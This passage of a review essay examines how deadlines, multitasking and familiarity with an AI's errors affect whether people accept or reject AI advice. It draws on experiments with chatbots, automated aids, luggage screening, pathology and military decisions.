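Researchers still disagree about how such people get there. According to a model by Bago and De Neys (2017), which Burič describes, a problem can trigger two quick answers at once, one from habit or association and one from well-learned knowledge, and the person goes with the stronger one. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2017), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, tested a related idea by asking people to judge on half the trials whether a conclusion followed logically, and on the other half whether it was believable. If people always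 processed belief first, belief should have interfered with judgements of logic, but logic should not have interfered with judgements of belief. The results favoured a model in which people process belief and logic in parallel.

There is little evidence that automatic knowledge helps people detect a conflict. Burič gave 196 participants simple problems with no tempting wrong answer and used the two-response method to measure how many they could solve intuitively. Those who solved more of them also did somewhat better on problems with a tempting wrong answer, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29 for the two types of problem. But their intuitive skill was related to only one of the measures of conflict detection, and it no longer predicted accuracy once Burič controlled for other variables. Burič suggests that people whose knowledge is fully automatic might not experience a conflict, in which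 case measures of conflict detection would miss them.

### A single process with a threshold

Some psychologists think that one process can explain both quick and slow answers. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that Evans and Stanovich's own model ends up much like the single-process theory they oppose. A common single-process model assumes that people accumulate evidence for each option until one option has enough to reach a threshold. A hurried person sets a lower threshold and so decides on less evidence.

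In such a model, time pressure can change people's choices without switching off a particular type of thinking. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) cites work by Chen and Krajbich (2018) in which time pressure amplified people's existing biases. It also warns against treating response times as a direct sign of intuition or deliberation, because people take longer when two options are hard to tell apart.

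The standard equation for this process can illustrate what happens when the options are to accept or reject an AI's advice:

P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2v(A + b))) ÷ (1 − e^(−4vA))

Here v is the average speed at which evidence for accepting builds up, A is the threshold, and b is the person's starting point, which is positive if they lean towards accepting and negative if they lean towards rejecting. The equation assumes that the evidence fluctuates randomly with a variance of 1 per second. In the table, v is 0.5 when the advice is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, so the evidence tends to favour the correct choice. The threshold is 1 with a deadline and 2 without. All these values are invented.

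| Starting point | Accepts wrong advice: no deadline | Accepts wrong advice: deadline | Rejects right advice: no deadline | Rejects right advice: deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the AI (b = 0.5) | 21% | 54% | 6% | 10% |
| Neutral (b = 0) | 12% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Leans against the AI (b = −0.5) | 6% | 10% | 21% | 54% |

A deadline makes every user less accurate. Those who generally trust the AI mostly make more mistakes by accepting wrong advice, while those who distrust it mostly do so by rejecting correct advice.

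### What practice with the AI's errors should change

The three accounts make different predictions about a user who has seen the AI's errors so often that they recognise without effort the kinds of case where it fails. This user is at the automatic end of Stanovich's scale, so load and deadlines should rarely stop them from noticing the problem. In Bago and De Neys's model, the outcome depends on whether the user's feeling that this is a bad case for the tool is stronger than their inclination to accept its answer. Practice should help, but the user could still accept a confident, well-presented answer.

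The threshold model implies that practice has a drawback. Practice would move the user's starting point inside the failure region towards rejection, as in the bottom row of the table. Under a deadline, the user would then accept only a little more wrong advice but reject much more correct advice. This matters because an AI is usually right more often than not, even in its failure region.

Knowledge of AI errors also differs from the knowledge used in reasoning experiments. Someone who has mastered proportions can see which tray to choose, but a radiologist who has mastered the tool's weaknesses can see only that its answer is doubtful and still has to look for the collapsed lung. Practice could therefore make it automatic to notice a doubtful answer without making it any faster to check the image.

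The two-response method could test whether people's knowledge of AI errors is automatic. Researchers would teach people to recognize a type of case the AI often gets wrong, then show them its advice on a series of cases. People would answer each case first under a deadline while doing a memory task, then again at their own pace. Both times, they would also say whether the advice needed checking. Those who flagged the right cases the first time would have automatic error knowledge, even if they needed the second stage to work out the answer.

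### Shaw and Nave's experiments

The most direct application of dual-process theory to AI advice is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (January 2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School. It reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including a small online repeat of the first.

Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles because so many people know the originals.

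A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. The table shows how accurate people were without the chatbot and how often they gave its answer after consulting it.

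| Study and condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Study 1 took place in a laboratory, where 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those who had it consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They solved 71.0% of puzzles correctly when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, while people working alone solved 45.8%. These figures include puzzles on which participants ignored the chatbot, so they show the effect of having it available. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall, at 77% against 65%, although about half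 its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the rate at which people followed wrong advice probably overstates how often people surrender. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving that same answer. Some participants who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would therefore have made the mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot did harm, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random.

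### Why a deadline did not increase deference

Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, 228 of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot for six puzzles and worked alone on one, chosen at random. The limit made the puzzles harder, since accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 percentage points. But people with the limit followed slightly less of the chatbot's wrong advice than people without it, at 72.3% against 74.6%, and they consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles instead of 54%. If a deadline makes people fall back on the AI's answer, they should have followed more of its wrong advice.

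The time limit did make people worse at correcting the chatbot. Shaw and Nave pooled data from all three studies on puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected that answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. In another 13.8%, up about 8 points, they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. Shaw and Nave also estimate that the odds of following wrong advice rather than correcting it were about three times as high under time pressure, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88.

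That odds ratio leaves out people who rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong, so it could rise just because fewer people found the right answer, even if they deferred no more often. The pooled shares also don't quite match the results of Study 2. They imply that people followed 80% of wrong advice under time pressure, not 72.3%. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave counted puzzles as wrong when people ran out of time, which might explain the gap.

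Either way, the deadline seems to have impaired the last part of the override, working out the right answer, more than the willingness to reject advice. People who resisted the chatbot had less time to find the answer themselves. A deadline can therefore make wrong advice more harmful without making people more deferential.

Two features of the experiment may have kept deference from rising under a deadline. People followed about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong advice even with unlimited time, so most of them were not checking it and a deadline could do little to reduce checking. Consulting the chatbot also took time, because participants had to open it, ask about the puzzle and read the reply, whereas their first guess was available immediately. A deadline might increase deference more when the AI's advice is already on the screen, as it is for the radiologist.

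Hurried participants may also have fallen back on their own first guess instead of the chatbot's answer. The chatbot's wrong answers matched intuition, so both defaults led to the same answer. Its right answers conflicted with intuition, and the share of people who followed them fell from 80.3% to 67.4% under the time limit, as one would expect if people were relying on their first guess. But the difference between the effects on right and wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = .102), and people running out of time to answer could have contributed to the fall.

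Correct advice still made up for much of the lost time among regular users of the chatbot. Among the 315 people who consulted it at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The remaining 170, who hardly used it, scored 34.0%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Other experiments on deadlines, with different tasks and AI tools, have produced different results.

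### Incentives, feedback and what participants knew

Study 3 was designed to make people think harder. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct advice, so they had not simply stopped trusting it.

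Shaw and Nave always combined the incentives with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback probably mattered, since a bonus alone made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Some of the improvement was unrelated to the chatbot, because puzzle accuracy without it also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Even with both incentives and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong advice.

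These results show how readily people defer to an AI, but not whether they fail to use what they know about its errors. Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that participants did not know the researchers had manipulated the chatbot. Its errors were also random, so participants could learn from the feedback in Study 3 that it was often wrong, but not which puzzles it would get wrong.

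In terms of Stanovich's three conditions, participants had the knowledge to solve many of the puzzles but didn't know where the AI was weak. A warning about particular puzzles might have led them to check more, and a deadline might then have reduced that checking by more. The flat rate of deference in Study 2 therefore doesn't show that people who know an AI's weak spots will keep using that knowledge under time pressure.

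The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusions. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reviews doubts about whether the Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people override an intuition in the moment. Rewording the puzzles makes them less familiar, but a person who can't do the arithmetic can still get one wrong, however suspicious they are of the chatbot.

### Does AI need a "System 3"?

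Shaw and Nave argue that dual-process theory should be extended to account for AI. They add a System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the brain in an AI, to the usual System 1 (intuition) and System 2 (deliberation). Nave explained in the Capitol Forum call that AI appears analytical, like System 2, but takes almost no effort to use, like System 1.

They also distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a limited task, such as doing arithmetic with a calculator, but stay in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students retained less mathematical knowledge with generative AI, when earlier tools such as calculators and search engines had caused no such decline. Others prefer the label "System 0", an idea that *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) connects with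 theories of extended cognition, in which some tools count as part of a person's thinking.

The default-interventionist model can explain the three experiments without a third system if an AI's answer can act as a default. It then predicts that people will do better when the answer is right and worse when it is wrong, and that incentives and feedback will lead to more corrections, as they did. Shaw and Nave suggest that feedback helps distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb such as "trust the AI", because feedback should weaken the rule of thumb. But people rejected wrong advice more than twice as often when they had both feedback and incentives, which fits a rule of thumb at least as well as surrender.

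Their measure of surrender is also too coarse to settle the matter. They counted people as surrendering if they consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer. This includes people who copied the answer without thinking, people who thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, and people who had already reached the same wrong answer. Only the first group fits the definition of surrender, and the experiments can't show how large it was.

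A fairer test of System 3 would give people the same answers and explanations but attribute them to another person or a printed solution sheet. If people deferred just as much, the results would apply to ready-made answers in general, and dual-process theory could explain them without adding a system for AI.

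## What deadlines do to reliance on advice

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but deadlines have had different effects in other experiments. Research on decisions made without AI helps explain why. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe how people under time pressure work faster, use less of the information, or switch to a simpler strategy. They usually speed up first and change strategy only when time is very short.

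A hurried radiologist could read a chest X-ray faster, look only where collapsed lungs usually show, or stop reading it and go by the AI tool's mark. Only the last option leaves the decision to the tool. But ignoring the tool also saves time, because the radiologist no longer has to take in its mark and compare it with their own reading. A deadline can therefore increase or reduce reliance, depending on whether the user finds it easier to skip the advice or their own inspection.

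Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, note that people under pressure also often stick to one way of solving a problem even when it isn't the best. In their own experiment, 16 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions and could ask a computer for a complete plan at any time. The experimenters told them the plan would obey the rules but probably not be the best one. So participants knew of a general weakness, but not which missions the computer would handle badly.

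Participants had five minutes to plan in the calm round. In the hurried round, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of heavier use of the computer's plans were twice as high in the hurried round (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the final plans did not detectably change. However, participants also had to plan twice in that round, which gave them an extra reason to ask for help regardless of time pressure.

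Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best score under time pressure trusted the computer, asked it for a new plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. That participant knew the plan would be imperfect and still had time to improve it, because the computer had done most of the planning.

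### When following the aid pays

Whether extra reliance does harm depends on how good the advice is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of high or low reliability. People with less time relied on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Because the experiment varied the aid's overall reliability, it shows how a deadline affects reliance in general, but not whether people still use what they know about the kinds of cases where an aid fails.

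A separate 2009 article by Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) followed this up by varying how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less when they were easy to find.

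A simple calculation can reproduce all these results. Suppose a user adopts the aid's answer in a share w of cases and uses their own judgement in the rest. If the aid is right with probability r and the user with probability h, then

accuracy = w × r + (1 − w) × h

In the table's invented example, the user adopts the aid's answer in 30% of cases without a deadline and 80% with one. The deadline also lowers the user's own accuracy, from 80% to 60% for hard targets and from 95% to 90% for easy ones.

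| Aid's accuracy | Targets | Accuracy without a deadline | Accuracy with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Hard | 84.5% | 88% |
| 95% | Easy | 95% | 94% |
| 60% | Hard | 74% | 60% |
| 60% | Easy | 84.5% | 66% |

The deadline improves accuracy only when the aid is reliable and the targets are hard. Without a deadline, users in that condition reject good advice in favour of their own worse judgement, and the deadline reduces this underreliance. With easy targets, their own judgement is already as good as the aid's, so relying on the aid more doesn't improve accuracy.

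The formula assumes that users are no more likely to follow the aid when it is right than when it is wrong. People who know where the aid fails can do better by following it outside the failure region and using their own judgement inside. A deadline could help them if it only stopped them from second-guessing the aid where it is strong, but it would do harm if it also led them to follow the aid inside the failure region. An experiment that varies only overall reliability can't distinguish these two effects.

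### Hurried searches for weapons in luggage

Airport security staff also have to search images quickly with help from software. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. Before half of the images appeared, a software aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat.

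The experimenters told participants that the aid might miss a threat or report one that wasn't there, and that they could choose whether to follow it. They did not say which bags it would get wrong. Out of every 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one threat, so it was right 85% of the time.

People judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five. The aid did not reduce this drop or make it detectably worse, and Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied on it more when hurried. People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The researchers point out that people had good reason not to rely much on an aid that was less accurate than they were. They also suggest that the earlier drone studies set much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid.

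The experiment also recorded how participants used their time. They saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. Under the tighter limit, they uncovered the image faster and, when the bag held no threat, gave up after searching less of it. These are the first two of Payne, Bettman and Johnson's responses to time pressure.

Hurried participants also used a pattern in the images. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the picture. With ten seconds per bag, people found threats equally well in the usual quarter and elsewhere. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in the usual quarter.

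This shows that people in a hurry can use a learned pattern, at least when the pattern is about where to look. A radiologist who knows where an AI tends to fail could likewise save their limited checking time for those areas. But threats in unusual places became easier to miss, and someone who checks only where the AI is known to fail will miss more of its errors elsewhere.

Participants with five seconds missed many more threats, but the experimenters counted late answers as "no threat", so some participants may have run out of time rather than wrongly judged the image safe.

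Time pressure did less damage when the aid was better. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at telling images with a target from those without one when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. Both time pressure and the aid made people search less. Rieger and Manzey take this as evidence that people followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly.

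Even so, people and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure. People who check advice less can still overrule good advice after a cursory look, which is all that a tight deadline allows.

### Seeing the advice before or after answering

In an advice-first arrangement, users see the AI's advice before they answer. In an answer-first arrangement, they answer, see the advice and can then change their answer. Rieger and Manzey compared these arrangements in two luggage-screening experiments from 2022, in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some had a highly reliable aid, some had a less reliable one, and some worked alone.

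When the advice came first, the shorter limit reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. When people inspected the bag before seeing the advice, the shorter limit reduced performance only for those without an aid, apparently because the advice made up for a hurried inspection. In most cases, people with an aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Later papers draw different conclusions about reliance from these results. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, cites them as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. A fall in performance is consistent with either interpretation, since people can do worse by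 accepting more bad advice or by rejecting more good advice. The results are better evidence about when advice protects performance than about how often people follow it.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) measured overreliance directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants treated sick aliens by using rules on the screen to work out which medicine matched the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom that supported its choice.

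The researchers don't report telling participants how accurate the AI was, and participants received no feedback after the practice puzzles. The AI's errors were random, so participants couldn't learn to expect them on particular kinds of puzzles. The results show how a deadline affects people who have to judge each recommendation on its merits.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Those under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down a suggested 60 seconds per alien. When the second clock ran out, it only turned red and showed negative numbers. In the table, an inferior medicine counts as half right, and overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people adopted. For each puzzle, people in the "mixed" group randomly received advice before answering, advice after answering or no advice.

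| Assistance | Overreliance: no timers | Overreliance: timers | Accuracy: no timers | Accuracy: timers | Seconds per puzzle: no timers | Seconds per puzzle: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice-first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Answer-first | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

Among people who saw the advice before answering, the timers raised overreliance from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = .008). Their overreliance was also significantly higher than that of people who answered first when both groups had timers, but not when neither did. The timers barely changed the advice-first group's accuracy, but people without AI lost far more accuracy, so the AI prevented most of the loss that time pressure would otherwise have caused.

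Accuracy held up partly because the extra overreliance affected few puzzles. The AI gave wrong or inferior advice on 40% of puzzles, and the timers made people follow that advice 18 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 7% of all puzzles. If people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time, accuracy would have fallen by between 3.6 points (if all the extra advice they followed was inferior) and 7.2 points (if it was all wrong). But they would have made mistakes on some of those puzzles anyway, so the loss was probably smaller. The same increase in overreliance could do much more harm if the AI's errors were more serious, such as missing a collapsed lung.

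People who saw the advice first also worked faster. At the average speeds in the table, someone under time pressure would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first and 22 if they answered before seeing it. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 22 and 17 points. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, cites this result to suggest that giving recommendations before an initial decision may be the better trade-off when time is short.

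That depends on how much harm mistakes do. On the same figures, answer-first would be the better arrangement if each point lost did more than about twice as much harm as each point gained did good, as is the case with many medical errors. The calculation is rough, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but it shows that speed and average accuracy aren't enough to choose between the arrangements.

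In the mixed group, however, overreliance was no higher with timers than without. Without timers, its members overrelied more on advice-first recommendations than people who always received them. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on advice they see less often. The difference disappeared under time pressure. Perhaps scarcity and time pressure both lead people to accept advice they could have checked, so adding one to the other makes little difference.

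### Hurried habits that outlast the deadline

The other experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found no significant increase in overreliance. Its 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them (p = .13).

A likely explanation is that people who had worked under time pressure kept working the same way after the timers disappeared. They spent 48 seconds on an advice-first puzzle without timers, compared with 76 seconds for the untimed group in a separate experiment, who never saw a timer. Their untimed shifts were therefore a poor guide to how unhurried people behave. Several other studies also tested the same people with and without deadlines, and may understate the effect for the same reason.

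*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) had already found such a carry-over. 72 students searched for targets over two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who began under time pressure found that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying in the second session even when they had enough time to overrule it. They performed just as well without the time pressure.

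This habit was useful because the aid was so good. It would be less useful to a radiologist who learns to accept the AI tool's marks during a busy week and then spends a quiet afternoon reading X-rays of patients who were lying down. Without the deadline, the radiologist would have time to check the marks but might not go back to checking them.

Some people also rely on advice more than others, whatever the deadline. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of the session who would overrely more in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavy reliers in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it, though answering first took them longer. The others were about as accurate either way on these puzzles and worked faster with advice first.

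This was an exploratory analysis of part of one group, so the result needs to be tested on a new sample. If it replicates, requiring everyone to answer first would slow down many people who don't need to.

### Less time to reconsider

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, a deadline can cut short either their initial look at the case or their later decision about whether to change the answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each stage separately. The effect of a shorter initial look on reliance depended on the task. Less time for the final decision usually made people follow the AI less.

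This contradicts the idea that hurried people just follow the AI's advice. Once someone has given an answer, keeping it is easiest, and Cao and colleagues found that people generally did. To change it, they have to take in the advice, compare it with their own reasoning and decide that it is better. A short deadline leaves less time to do this.

The threshold model described earlier predicts the same pattern if people start out leaning towards whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. A deadline should then make people accept more wrong advice when they see it before answering, and reject more correct advice when they see it afterwards.

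Relying less on AI is therefore not necessarily an improvement. A doctor with ten seconds to reconsider a wrong diagnosis may keep it even when the AI's is right. How often people follow the AI does not show whether the recommendations they rejected were wrong, or whether they used what they knew about its errors.

A deadline on the initial look could have the opposite effect, because it makes the person's own answer less trustworthy, which is a good reason to give the advice more weight. When one deadline covers both stages, these effects may partly cancel. In the answer-first group with timers, Swaroop and colleagues suggested 60 seconds for the initial answer and 20 for reconsidering it. Overreliance rose only a little, from 0.36 to 0.44, but it isn't possible to tell from the experiment how much each limit contributed.

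### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of these participants were novices, but *Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

The AI was a working system, not a simulation. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts could see which cells it had detected. Their training before the experiment covered the interface and the task but did not cover where the AI tended to fail.

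Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of genetic test. Experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of the 280 judgements without a countdown and 19 of the 280 with one, or about 7% in both conditions. But in these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

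Time pressure seemed to make errors from bad advice larger but not more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure of either finding. The estimates varied so much that the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so chance alone could easily produce it. The equal counts are also compatible with a true rate under time pressure of anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it. These rough calculations treat every judgement as independent, although each expert made several.

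The statistical evidence is stronger that the countdown increased reliance on the AI overall. The average weight of advice rose, as mentioned earlier. Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to predict each aided estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

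But the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and in the second round they saw the AI's figure before answering again. This was closer to advice-first than the formula for weight of advice implies. The countdown may also have made their original estimates less consistent, and so a poorer guide to what they would say two weeks later. That could make the AI's figure look more influential even if the experts gave it no more thought. The rise in reliance is plausible but may be smaller than it appears.

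The AI improved the experts' accuracy on average. The countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. The AI may have reduced the harm from time pressure, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports reliance of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. It is an earlier paper on the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. It also reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, so they seem to have had little sense that their judgements were less secure.

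Rosbach and colleagues warn that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. In practice, a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult image and make up the time on other cases, but the experiment did not allow this.

### Military decisions in four seconds

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds. For some decisions, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, it would remove a threat to allied troops but could also harm civilians or infrastructure.

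Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where it was justified, 2% of those where it was wrong and 60% of the difficult ones.

This is weak evidence that reliance stayed the same. The analysis compares how often people attacked, not how often they followed the recommendation. If the AI recommended attacking in some difficult scenarios and holding back in others, people could follow it much more often without changing the overall attack rate. In the clear scenarios, almost everyone already made the right choice, so advice could change little. The paper doesn't report how accurate the recommendations were or what participants knew about their errors.

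Participants felt less responsible when they had the AI's advice, rating their responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The shorter time limit also lowered the average rating, from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to overreliance, but people may also feel less responsible for a four-second decision because they had no time to think about it. If feeling less responsible does affect behaviour, it could discourage people from checking the advice by making the loss from an error seem less like their own.

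A study by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), which Salatino and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring reliance. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on each mission. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A deadline should do the most harm in this situation, because the advice was already there and people had to find a reason to reject it.

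### Why the results conflict

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after answering themselves partly explains the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders on the same puzzles and found that, under time pressure, people overrelied more when the advice came first. Cao and colleagues found that people who had already answered relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider. Under a deadline, people seem to stick with whichever answer they have first, their own or the AI's.

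However, order can't explain why the hurried luggage screeners in the 2021 experiment did not depend more on their aid, which advised them first. The aid's reliability probably explains it. With five seconds per bag, people's accuracy fell to roughly the aid's level of 85%, so even then they would have gained little by always following it. Rice and colleagues' participants had more to gain from the highly reliable aid. But those with the unreliable aid did worse under time pressure, which suggests people in a hurry don't always notice when an aid isn't worth following.

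The effect of a deadline also depends on how quickly people can check the advice. If a gun is obvious in the X-ray, people can find it in a few seconds, so a tighter limit gives them little reason to use the aid. In the alien puzzles, the timers gave people enough time to confirm that a recommended medicine was acceptable, but discouraged the longer check of whether it was the best, which required working through the others.

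People may also need time to get the advice. When they are in a hurry, they are more likely to turn to an AI if using it saves them time. Boussemart and colleagues' participants could get a complete plan from the computer almost at once, and they asked for more help when time was short. Shaw and Nave's chatbot took time to consult, and people used it slightly less under a time limit.

These explanations came after the results, and the experiments differ in many other ways, including how severe the time limit was. Several of the explanations have direct support from an experiment that varied one factor, such as the order of advice or the difficulty of the targets, while keeping the task the same. Nobody has varied all the factors together, so it isn't clear which would have the stronger effect when they conflict. For example, people under a deadline have a reason to follow a highly reliable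 AI, but if they answer before seeing its advice, they may keep their own answer.

Comparing people who happened to decide quickly or slowly doesn't solve the problem. In Johnson's experiment on an invented bone disease, participants chose their own pace. Those who took longer over a decision were less likely to accept correct advice from the AI and more likely to keep a correct answer of their own, but they may have taken longer because they already disagreed with the AI. Cao and colleagues controlled how long people had and found the opposite relation between time and reliance.

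Some newer work nonetheless treats the effect of deadlines as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI. The paper tests the measure by giving 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 four hours. Both groups could use any AI tools. Because earlier research links time pressure to greater reliance, a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores on average.

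This tests both the measure and the assumption that hurried programmers rely more on AI. If the two groups' scores were the same, the measure might be poor, or the hurried programmers might have relied on AI no more than the others. The assumption is more plausible here than in some other tasks, because AI can write code much faster than a person and checking that code takes time. But a programmer with one hour could also drop some features instead of asking the AI to build them.

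A radiologist with a surgeon waiting faces nearly all the conditions that increase reliance. The AI tool's mark is already on the screen, the tool is usually right, and comparing the X-ray with older scans takes minutes. For most X-rays, the deadline would do little harm and might even stop the radiologist from overruling good advice. The tool is less reliable on X-rays taken with the patient lying down, but its mark looks the same and the comparison takes just as long. The radiologist's only reason to check is then knowing that the tool is less reliable on these X-rays. None of these experiments gave participants such knowledge and tested whether they would still use it under a deadline.

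## Dividing attention between the AI and other tasks

A deadline cuts the time for checking an AI's advice, but a second task can do harm even when there is plenty of time, because it takes attention. A radiologist who is on the phone with a surgeon may look at an X-ray for as long as usual but take in less of it. Or the radiologist may notice that the patient was lying down, but remember only after the call that the AI tool performs poorly on such images.

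Forgetting an AI's weakness until it is too late is a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Most experiments on automation and multitasking instead measure monitoring, which is how closely people watch a system that is supposed to run by itself.

### Monitoring automation while doing other work

Much of this research goes back to a flight simulation in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

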